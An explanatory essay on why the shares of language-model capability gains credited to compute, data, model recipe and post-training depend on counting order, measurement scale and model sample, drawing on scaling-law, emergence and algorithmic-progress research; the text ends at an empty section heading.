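# Why shares of AI capability gains assigned to compute, data, architecture and post-training do not add up

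## What it means to divide a capability gain among its causes

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, with further training, to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. Newer models usually beat older ones on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and people who forecast or regulate the technology want to know why. Explanations draw on four causes: scale, data, the model recipe and post-training. Scale is the size of the training run, usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. For pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from a mass of text, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are words or pieces of words. Data here means the quality and mixture of that text, since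 its quantity is part of scale. The model recipe is the architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, their starting values and the training schedule. Post-training is any training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning on examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

Studies often report the credit in percentages. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 60–95% of the gains in language modelling between 2012 and 2023 to growing compute and the remainder to better algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of performance differences among frontier models (the best-scoring models of their day) to compute. A causal share depends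 on what would have happened otherwise, so it is misleading to read these percentages like shares of a household budget, which record actual payments.

Suppose a new model beats an old one by 40 points, and someone says that 60% of the gain came from compute. This could mean that the old model would have gained 24 points if it had been trained with the new compute and otherwise unchanged, or that the new model would lose 24 points if it were trained with only the old compute. Both readings compare a real model with a third one that, in most cases, nobody has trained. Developers rarely have a reason to train it, since an outdated recipe at full scale costs about as much as a new product and would find few buyers. In the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho notes that we can't tell from data on existing models what a tenfold larger version of GPT-4,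 which OpenAI released in 2023, would have achieved with the techniques of its time. An experiment could show this, but it would be expensive.

### One gain counted in two orders

Missing models are a practical problem that money could solve, but a second problem would remain. In the following invented example, only compute and post-training change, and a developer has trained all four combinations and scored them on the same benchmark.

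| | Without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 30 | 32 |
| New compute | 50 | 70 |

More compute alone raises the score from 30 to 50, and post-training alone raises it from 30 to 32. Together they raise it to 70, a gain of 40 points. The post-training might, for example, teach a model to check its own working, which helps little if the model can't tell good working from bad. Counting compute first assigns 20 points to compute and the remaining 20 to post-training. If post-training is counted first, it gets 2 points and compute gets 38. Compute's share of the gain is therefore 50% or 95% depending on the order, although both calculations are correct and both add up to 40 points.

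The two separate gains, each measured from the old model, sum to only 22. The 18 points left over are the interaction, the part of a joint gain that the separate gains do not add up to:

interaction = 70 − 50 − 32 + 30 = 18.

An engineer can also start from the new model and work backward. The usual method is ablation, which means removing one component at a time from a finished system and measuring how much performance drops. Here, going back to the old compute lowers the score by 38 points, and removing the post-training lowers it by 20. These losses sum to 58 points, or 145% of the 40-point gain, so the same 18 points now appear as a surplus.

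The four scores do not determine which cause the 18 points belong to, and the area of a rectangle shows why. Suppose a field 4 metres long and 3 wide grows to 6 by 5, so that its area rises from 12 to 30 square metres. The extra length alone would have added 6 square metres, and the extra width alone 8. The remaining 4 are in the new 2-by-2 corner, which exists only because the field became both longer and wider. Measuring that corner more precisely would not show whether it belongs to length or to width. Similarly, the developer has already trained all four combinations, and rerunning them would only make the figure of 18 more precise.

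The order in which a model was built does not settle how to divide the gain. A base model exists before its post-training begins, which might suggest counting compute first and crediting it with 20 points. But that is only the order of production, and a developer may have bought the larger run because post-training was known to work well on large models. Build order also helps little when comparing generations, because a new model typically changes several things at once. Ho and colleagues list the simultaneous arrival of better algorithms and larger scale among the reasons their own estimates are uncertain. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, avoids choosing an order by averaging each cause's added gain over all possible orders. People may have good reasons to adopt this convention for splitting the 18 points, but it does not show that those points belong to any particular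 cause.

Computer scientists have occasionally tested the missing combinations. Ho and colleagues describe a test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) of SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The three researchers ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two mismatched pairs solved similar numbers of problems, so the researchers concluded that better algorithms had mattered as much as better hardware. This is far better evidence than a trend line, but strictly it shows only that each improvement achieved about as much as the other when introduced alone. If new solvers on new machines solve more problems than the two separate gains predict, the excess comes from combining the improvements and cannot be assigned to either one alone.

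### Lewontin's bricklayers

Geneticists argued over the same point half a century ago. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) criticized attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he wrote, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. He held that when causes interact to produce a single event, assigning quantities to them is conceptually impossible, not just difficult.

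Scientists had a standard way around this, the analysis of variance. It estimates how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with variation in genes, rather than how much of one person's height is due to genes. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original object of study with another, almost without anyone noticing. The result also depends on who is in the population.

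The four invented scores show how shares of variance depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose 90% of the models are small, and half of the models of each size have had post-training. Post-training then accounts for about 4% of the variance in scores, compute for 87%, and their interaction for the remainder. If 90% of the models are large instead, the share of post-training rises to 50% and that of compute falls to 46%, even though each type of model still has the score given in the table. Shares also vary between real samples. Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 32% of the variation in benchmark performance across their 809 models, and 45% when they keep only the models of major developers. Both figures may be right for their samples, but neither describes compute independently of the sample.

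Others have criticized and refined Lewontin's position. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, treats it as widely accepted that in a single case neither of two entangled causes deserves particular credit, yet allows that across a population one of them may be responsible for more of the variation. That leaves room for statements about a set of models that would make no sense about one model. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur effects with measurable factors. Knowing that one plant variety outgrows another identifies an effect, but finding the gene or soil nutrient responsible takes further investigation. This objection does not make the percentages valid, but the distinction matters for language models. Training compute is measured in operations, while "better data" and "better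 post-training" are names for bundles of decisions that a developer may never have published.

### When the shares do exist

Lewontin notes an important exception. If the effects add, as with the two men who both lay bricks, each cause makes the same difference whatever the level of the other, and the shares no longer depend on the order or the population. If the table's score for the model with both improvements were 52 instead of 70, compute would add 20 points with or without post-training, and post-training would add 2 with or without the extra compute. Compute's share would then be 20 of the 22 points, or 91%, whichever improvement came first.

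Whether effects add depends on the scale used to measure them. The area of the field is not the sum of a length part and a width part, but the logarithm of the area is the logarithm of the length plus the logarithm of the width. On that scale there is no corner left to assign, and length accounts for 44% of the growth whether it is counted first or second. Logarithms also suit running times. In work summarised by Ho and colleagues, Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020 for linear programming, a standard kind of optimization problem. Better algorithms made the solvers 9 times faster and better hardware made them another 20 times faster, for a total of 180. In logarithms, hardware accounts for 58% of that speed-up. But multiplying the two factors assumes that the new algorithms would also have made the solvers 9 times faster on the old machines. Ho and colleagues also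 report that the greatest advance was on problems that had previously been intractable. The old solvers never finished those problems, so there is no old running time from which to calculate a speed-up.

Whether effects add depends on the scale used to measure them. A researcher who chooses a scale because the effects add on it still has to explain why that scale matters. For example, the logarithm of a rectangular plot's area is the sum of the logarithms of its length and width, but a buyer of land pays by the square metre.

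### Compute as a common unit

Researchers who compare improvements across benchmarks often express each improvement as an amount of compute instead of in points. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this for techniques applied after initial training. Researchers measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, then apply the improvement without changing C and measure the higher performance. They then estimate C′, the training compute needed to reach that higher performance without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio C′/C. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain. If a method lets a run of 10²⁴ FLOP match an ordinary run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its CEG is 5 and the run's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

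Ho and colleagues extrapolate that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Effective compute therefore grew about 22-billion-fold, and they credit physical compute with slightly under two-thirds of this growth. In logarithms, physical compute contributes 6 of about 10.3 factors of ten, or 58%. Their range of 60–95% for compute's share comes from a Shapley calculation on a different quantity, the fall in the model's predicted error on text. The two sets of shares cover much the same history, and each is correct for the quantity it divides.

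*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines effective compute as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, but cautions that this product is sufficient only if algorithmic progress is worth the same factor at every scale. Improvements can also interact, so that multiplying their separate gains gives the wrong total even when each is measured as a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured these gains by varying the components of a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, one at a time. Starting from an older architecture, the LSTM, the product of the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The separate results alone would therefore have overstated the joint effect almost threefold,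 and a pie chart of them would not have shown the error.

### Algorithmic progress as a residual

In the examples so far, the named causes could be switched on and off. For many historical estimates, researchers instead measure compute, predict how much improvement it should have brought, and label the remainder, usually as algorithmic progress. Economists have long done something similar in growth accounting, where they take the growth of a country's output, subtract what additional capital and labour would explain, and treat the rest as a gain in productivity. This remainder is called the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. It includes new technology, but also better management, errors in the statistics for capital, and anything else that raised output but was not subtracted.

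The construction in Ho and colleagues shows how a remainder of this kind arises for language models. They begin with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss L (its error in predicting text, so lower is better) to its number of parameters N and of training tokens D. Then they let the calendar year Y improve both terms:

L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

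E is the error that no amount of scale removes, Y₀ is a reference year, and the fitted rates a and b represent algorithmic progress. The formula tracks that progress only by year, so if 2022 models do better than 2018 models with the same N and D, the improvement counts as algorithmic progress whether it came from a new optimizer or cleaner text. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate better data from better use of data, and add that researchers may have gradually adopted more favourable ways of running the tests. The accounting also divides data between scale, which includes the number of tokens, and algorithmic progress, which includes their quality.

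In the essay for the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho now considers the phrase "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer for this reason, and suspects that much of the measured gain came from better data. One of Ho's examples is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The measured gain from distillation depends on which training runs are counted. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and its own training run used 3% as much compute as BERT's. An analyst who counts only DistilBERT's run records an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. If BERT's run is included, DistilBERT required slightly more compute than BERT, so there is no efficiency gain.

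Splitting the unexplained remainder into more categories does not necessarily identify its causes. Mertens and colleagues divide what compute leaves unexplained among the release period, the developer and the individual model. The developer's part can include proprietary datasets, teacher models, fine-tuning and engineering skill. The individual model's part covers every other influence on performance and accounts for 32–47% of the variation, depending on the sample.

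A remainder also includes interactions. Suppose an analyst knows only two of the four invented scores, 30 for the old model and 70 for the new one, and has a reliable scaling curve showing that the extra compute alone would have raised the old model's score to 50. Subtraction leaves 20 points, half of the total gain, which the analyst reports as algorithmic progress. Post-training alone would have added only 2 points. The other 18 appeared because post-training was applied to a larger model, and the analyst assigned all of them to algorithms by counting compute first.

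## How the choice of score creates or removes interactions

The invented scores of 30, 32, 50 and 70 were percentages of test problems solved, and their 18-point interaction is specific to that scale. Researchers often convert such percentages to log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 73.1% becomes 1 and 95.3% becomes 3. The conversion stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the step from 95.3% to 99.3% becomes as large as the step from 26.9% to 73.1%.

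Suppose that more compute and a better model recipe each add 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer, with or without the other. On this scale they do not interact, and each accounts for 50% of the joint gain, whichever is added first. When the same results are converted to accuracy, the shares instead depend on the old model's accuracy.

| Starting log-odds | Accuracy with neither | With one | With both | Approximate shares, first and second cause | Interaction |
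|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 32% and 68% | +24 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| +1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 85% and 15% | −18 points |

When the starting point is −3, the two causes appear to reinforce each other in accuracy. From +1 the interaction is negative, because little room is left below 100%. An engineer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the recipe needs large models to work, and a colleague testing stronger models might conclude that compute had made it redundant, but neither would have learned anything about the recipe. From −2 the effects also add in accuracy, but only because the three scores are symmetric around 50%.

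Log-odds do not remove every interaction, and the 18-point interaction is one that remains. In log-odds, post-training adds 0.09 to the model with old compute (from 30% to 32%) and 0.85 to the model with new compute (from 50% to 70%). The effects would add only on a scale where those two gains are equal. Such a scale can be constructed, but it is hard to think of a reason to use it.

### Interactions that survive a change of scale

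Psychologists met this problem in experiments on memory. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) made one example well known. People try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, and the probability of recall falls further in one condition than in the other. This does not show that people forget faster in that condition, because psychologists use recall to learn about the information in memory, and they rarely know the function that connects the two. Loftus drew four possible functions, all increasing. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it, and one reversed it, so that forgetting was slower in the condition where it had seemed faster. Knowing that the function is S-shaped does not help unless we know its exact form, because an S-curve bends one way at the bottom and the other way at the top.

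Some interactions survive every increasing change of scale. Suppose a new recipe raises a large model's accuracy from 70% to 80% but lowers a small model's from 10% to 5%. An increasing change of scale keeps the scores in the same order, so the recipe will still help the large model and harm the small one. Loftus called this a crossover. With two causes at two levels each, it is the only kind of interaction that no such change can remove.

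Even here, whether the recipe helps on average depends on the scale, because its average effect is +2.5 points in accuracy but −0.10 in log-odds. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) states the general rule that, of the three effects an experiment of this form yields (the average effect of each cause and their interaction), the smallest is always uninterpretable.

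With three levels of each cause, researchers can sometimes show that no increasing rescaling of the score will make the effects add, even when there is no crossover. Loftus describes the test, which comes from measurement theory. Take recipes P, Q and R, each trained at compute levels C1, C2 and C3, and suppose that their effects add on some scale, with each symbol standing for the contribution of that recipe or level. If R at C2 beats Q at C3, then R + C2 > Q + C3. If Q at C1 beats P at C2, then Q + C1 > P + C2. Adding the inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives R + C1 > P + C3. So R at C1 must beat P at C3, and if it does not, no increasing scale will make the effects add. A developer could apply this test with nine small training runs, without first choosing a scale.

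Changing the score can destroy additivity as easily as it can remove an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h but about 14 minutes if it is 60, so equal changes in speed produce unequal changes in travel time. They also surveyed a year of articles in the journal *Psychology and Aging* and judged that only 4 of 66 reported interactions could not be removed by rescaling. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that the problem affects yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales with floors and ceilings. Benchmark accuracy is an average of yes-or-no outcomes on a bounded scale, so both warnings apply to it.

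These results apply when we re-express a single measurement, such as by converting accuracy to log-odds. Switching to a different measurement can even reverse the ranking of the models. For example, a post-trained model may score higher than its base model with one attempt per problem but lower with many.

### From loss to exact match

Pretraining loss, like a benchmark score, can make the credit each cause gets depend on the order in which the causes are counted. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose two causes each halve the part of the loss that scale can still remove, taking it from 1.0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The cause counted first gets two-thirds of the credit, but if we measure the change in the logarithm of that part instead, each gets half.

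Exact match curves much more sharply because a model gets credit only if its whole answer is right. If a task has k steps and the model completes each one independently with probability p, its expected score is p^k. Suppose two causes each add 10 percentage points to the success rate per step, starting from 70%.

| Steps in the task | Score with neither | With one | With both | Share of the cause counted first |
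|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 25% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 3% |

The models and the causes are the same in every row, so lengthening the task alone cuts the first cause's share from half to almost nothing. Taking the logarithm of the score would give the first cause about 53% at every length, since ln(p^k) is k × ln(p). The formula shows the direction of the distortion better than its size, because real steps are rarely independent. An early mistake can spoil later steps, and a model may notice a mistake and correct it.

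### The debate over sudden abilities

The same formula was central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" as abilities that large models have but small models lack, and that cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. In their plots, scores stayed near their lowest level over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

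A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If loss falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly too, but a score that requires several tokens to all be right turns this into a steep curve. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scores, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option receives the highest probability.

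They then rescored the arithmetic answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct. The jump disappeared, although the answers were the same. With more test problems, even the smallest models' accuracy was above chance. They also produced jumps in image models by choosing strict enough scores, and they knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such models.

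They did not claim that every sudden ability is an illusion, and later work suggests they were right to be careful. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same text and plotted their scores against loss instead of size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the models performed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On MMLU, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which has no all-or-nothing step.

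*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results form two separate clusters even on a continuous score, so strict scoring cannot be the whole explanation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo counted jumps on BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would not have met their threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

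Sparse data can also make a smooth curve look discontinuous. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto re-examined four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). The scores followed smooth S-curves when the plot included dozens of models instead of about five.

Scoring and sparse data seem to explain many of the reported jumps, but not all. Whether a curve is discontinuous or just steep matters little for dividing credit, because even a smooth S-curve can move a cause's share from 32% to 85%, as in the log-odds example.

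Flat stretches in a score are a more serious problem. If two models both score exactly 25% on four-option questions, no change of scale can separate them, even if one is much closer to learning the task. Wagenmakers and colleagues class as borderline those interactions in which one cause appears to have no effect at one level of the other. They warn against relying on these when performance is at chance, because small differences are very hard to detect there. So if better data seem to help a large model a great deal and a small one not at all, it is worth testing the small model on more questions, or with a finer score, before concluding that the data help only at scale.

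### What loss leaves out

Dividing credit by reductions in loss, as Ho and colleagues did, avoids the distortion that accuracy introduces. The resulting shares would apply to benchmarks only if a given reduction in loss always produced the same improvement in ability.

Loss comes closest to determining benchmark scores when the training data stay the same. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of the same corpus, scored alike on 12 test sets whenever their losses were equal. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) extends this to models with randomized architectures, but adds that the curve linking loss to ability is not always predictable and sometimes reverses direction. Changing the data can put models on a different curve, so better data may improve a benchmark score without lowering the loss. An analysis that measures gains by loss would give the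 data no credit for that improvement.

Losses measured on different text are not comparable, because some text is easier to predict. A mediocre model tested on repetitive forms can have a lower loss than an excellent model tested on poetry. Researchers usually address this by testing all models on the same validation text, but then the choice of text matters. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined models trained on two large corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, the two groups of models followed the same curve with loss measured on C4. With loss measured on computer code instead, training on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which corpus looked better.

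Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also make losses hard to compare, because loss is an average per token and different tokenizers produce tokens of different lengths. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 with tokens averaging 4 bytes, and model B has a loss of 2.2 on the same text with tokens averaging 5 bytes. A has the lower loss per token, but B has the lower loss per byte, at 0.44 compared with 0.50. Dividing by bytes corrects for the tokenizer but not for the choice of text.

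Even when loss is measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, it often predicts benchmark scores poorly. Of 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues reviewed, only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The others were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or got worse over part or all of the range. The data come from earlier studies that may share biases, and some of the irregularity may reflect poor measurement. For example, the BoolQ task showed no trend in one study, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses, but showed one in another study with a wider range.

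Multiple-choice accuracy tracks training compute less closely than the log-probability of the correct option does, partly because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this on a science test called ARC Challenge. The log-probability of the correct option correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After they divided the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options offered, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further. For example, suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 2% to 4% and that of a wrong option from 1% to 5%. The larger model gets the question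 wrong even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the smaller model did.

Averaging also discards information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes the common practice of fitting an S-curve from average loss to accuracy, which assumes that the average contains everything relevant to every task. It instead uses a neural network to predict future accuracy from earlier scores and the losses on individual tokens.

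### Whether log-odds are the right scale

The case for log-odds rests on more than convenience. Ruan and colleagues build on earlier findings that, within a family of models made by the same recipe, accuracy follows an S-curve as compute grows. In log-odds the S-curve becomes a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ β · log(C) + α,

where C is training compute and each family has its own slope β and starting level α. To compare families, Ruan and colleagues condensed the standard benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families into three measures of general capability. They fitted S-curves from these measures to harder tasks, using only the weaker models, and predicted the stronger ones well. They also published their formulas in advance and later tested them on 20 new models. Mertens and colleagues, too, work in log-odds in their regressions.

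This is good evidence that the curve is useful for forecasting, but it does not show that causes add in log-odds. The equation allows each family its own slope, β. If a new recipe changes only α, it raises log-odds by the same amount at every level of compute, so the effects of recipe and compute add. If it raises β from 1.0 to 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute, its advantage over the old recipe grows by 0.5 in log-odds with each such increase, and the interaction remains after the conversion to log-odds.

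A good fit does not show that log-odds is the right scale either. Ruan and colleagues report that their main capability measure rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9 within model families (1 would be a perfect fit). But that measure is a weighted average of ordinary benchmark scores, with no conversion to log-odds. A straight line in accuracy and an S-curve can both fit well because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. They diverge near 0% and 100%, where the choice of scale changes the shares most.

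Benchmarks also average over questions of different difficulty. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer start at −3 on half the questions and +1 on the other half, and each of two causes adds 2 to the log-odds on every question. Average accuracy rises from 38.9% to 61.1% with the first cause and to 86.2% with both. In log-odds of that average, the first cause adds 0.90 and the second adds 1.38, so they interact on the benchmark even though their effects add on every question.

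Correcting for guessing also changes the shares. In log-odds, a rise in accuracy from 30% to 40% on four-option questions makes up 26% of a total rise from 30% to 70%. If we first subtract the 25% that a model would get by guessing and rescale the remainder to run from 0% to 100%, that share becomes 41%.

Even a perfect fit would not show how much the scores matter to the people who use the models. When two causes raise accuracy from 73.1% to 95.3% and then to 99.3%, a company that earns a fixed amount per solved problem gets about 85% of its extra revenue from the cause counted first. A hospital may care more about the factor by which errors fall. The first cause reduces errors by a factor of 5.7 and the second by a further factor of 7.1, so the hospital might reasonably give slightly more credit to the second. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that the best score arguably depends on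 human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether people judge models by thresholds. Some users surely do. Someone who can only use a system that is right 99% of the time gets no benefit from either cause alone, so the whole benefit is interaction.

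## Architecture and training methods whose gains depend on compute

A compute-equivalent gain avoids some of the problems with scores. An engineer only has to know when two models perform equally well to find that a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten. Models with equal accuracy also have equal log-odds, so the gain stays the same under any increasing transformation of the score. It can still change with the amount of compute, in which case researchers call the improvement scale-dependent. Some of the most important improvements in language modelling appear to be scale-dependent.

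The reason lies in the slopes of scaling curves. For models built by one method, the reducible loss (the part of the loss that more scale can still remove) usually falls as a power of training compute. Suppose it is a·C^(−α) for an old method and b·C^(−β) for a new one. With compute C, the old method reaches a·C^(−α). The new method reaches the same loss with a budget C_new that satisfies

b · C_new^(−β) = a · C^(−α).

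Solving for C_new and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = C / C_new = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every compute budget. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing for as long as both power laws hold. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, so every 100,000-fold rise in compute multiplies it by 10. If β is smaller than α, the gain shrinks as compute rises, and beyond some budget the new method is worse than the old one.

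In this formula, C is the old method's compute. Davidson and colleagues instead define the gain starting from the improved model's compute, so the same two curves give a gain that grows as C^0.25. A 100,000-fold rise in compute then multiplies the gain by about 18 instead of 10. Two analysts could report these different growth rates even if they agreed about every model.

Because the slopes differ, the method's share of the credit again depends on order. Suppose the two methods with these exponents both have a reducible loss of 1 at the same small budget.

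| Reducible loss | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Budget 100,000 times larger | 0.40 | 0.32 |

If developers add the new method before increasing compute, it brings no improvement, and the whole gain is attributed to compute. If they add it afterwards, it accounts for 20% of the fall in the logarithm of the reducible loss. An engineer who tested it only at the small budget would probably discard it.

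### LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences in slope between real methods. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on C4, a large collection of web text. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a running memory. A Transformer compares the tokens of a passage directly with one another and can process them all at once during training.

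The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the loss used to compare small models, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so by the formula above the gain grows as C^0.28. Raising it from 7.9 to 29 takes roughly a hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

Most of the changes researchers have made to Transformers since 2017 behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues tested a Transformer with four later improvements reversed: a newer activation function, a different normalization step, rotary position encoding and a cosine learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. Taken literally, that difference would make the modern version's advantage grow 1.6-fold over a 100,000-fold rise in compute, while its advantage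 over the LSTM would grow 25-fold. The choice of optimizer also had little effect on the exponent. On Transformers, the older method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW, the standard optimizer.

Most gains in the ablations were small, and their sizes varied widely. Moving the normalization step to before each layer improved efficiency by 87%, while simplifying that step added 9%. The learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

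These separate gains overstate the components' combined effect, which was predicted to be 21.7 but measured at 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to fitting a Model T engine into an otherwise modern car. The car might run far worse than a Model T ever did because its other parts do not suit the engine, and repeating the test with each part would overstate every part's contribution. Some components also suit only one architecture. Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, helps Transformers, but most leading LSTMs used other optimizers.

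The direction of the overstatement is more certain than its size. In the paper's first version, the separate gains of the four reversed improvements multiply to 3.43, while the fitted curves give a joint gain of only 1.33. If the joint gain is instead read directly from individual training runs, without fitting a curve, it is 2.7, which is still less than 3.43, but most of the discrepancy disappears.

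### Splitting a budget between parameters and tokens

One scale-dependent improvement required no new component. A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it. Later researchers traced the earlier recommendation to the small models it was based on, to parameters left out of the count, and to a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

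Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of the correction without training any models. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula as the truth,

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, and compared the losses it predicts under each rule. With 10²² FLOP, the 2020 rule leads to about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.23. Chinchilla scaling leads to about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.14. An LLM developer following the newer rule could have reached 2.23 with less than a third of the compute. Their formula for the gain gives these values:

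| Training compute under the 2020 rule | Compute-equivalent gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 |

As compute increases, the gain first shrinks and then grows, because the 2020 rule happens to be almost right near 10¹⁹ FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post by a writer who says they have no experience training language models, suggests that the error went uncorrected until 2022 because it mattered little until training runs became very large and because finding it required many expensive runs.

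This correction is also hard to assign to one cause. At 10²² FLOP, it means training a model on eight times as much text, so an analyst might credit data. But the text is no better than before, and parameters and tokens are both parts of scale. Another analyst might call the correction algorithmic progress, because researchers worked out the better rule.

### Reconstructing the historical gain

To estimate the total gain up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the largest training runs of that year, at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They then added the Chinchilla correction and other studies' estimates for methods they had not tested. The total in the current version of the paper is 3,360×. The switches to Transformers and to Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of roughly 1,300, and everything else contributes a factor of about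 2.6.

Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000× over a similar period. On a logarithmic scale, the reconstruction accounts for 81% of that gain, which still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. That factor could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements, or errors in either estimate.

If the reconstruction is broadly right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was one invention whose benefit grew with compute budgets. Suppose developers switch once from the old method (exponent 0.08) to the new one (exponent 0.10) and never improve their methods again. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier compute has grown 4.2-fold a year. The growth formula then implies that an analyst who compares each year's best model with the old method would record efficiency growth of about 43% a year. Because compute rose over the same years, a trend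 fitted by year cannot easily separate one invention's growing benefit from a series of new inventions.

### Choosing the reference algorithm

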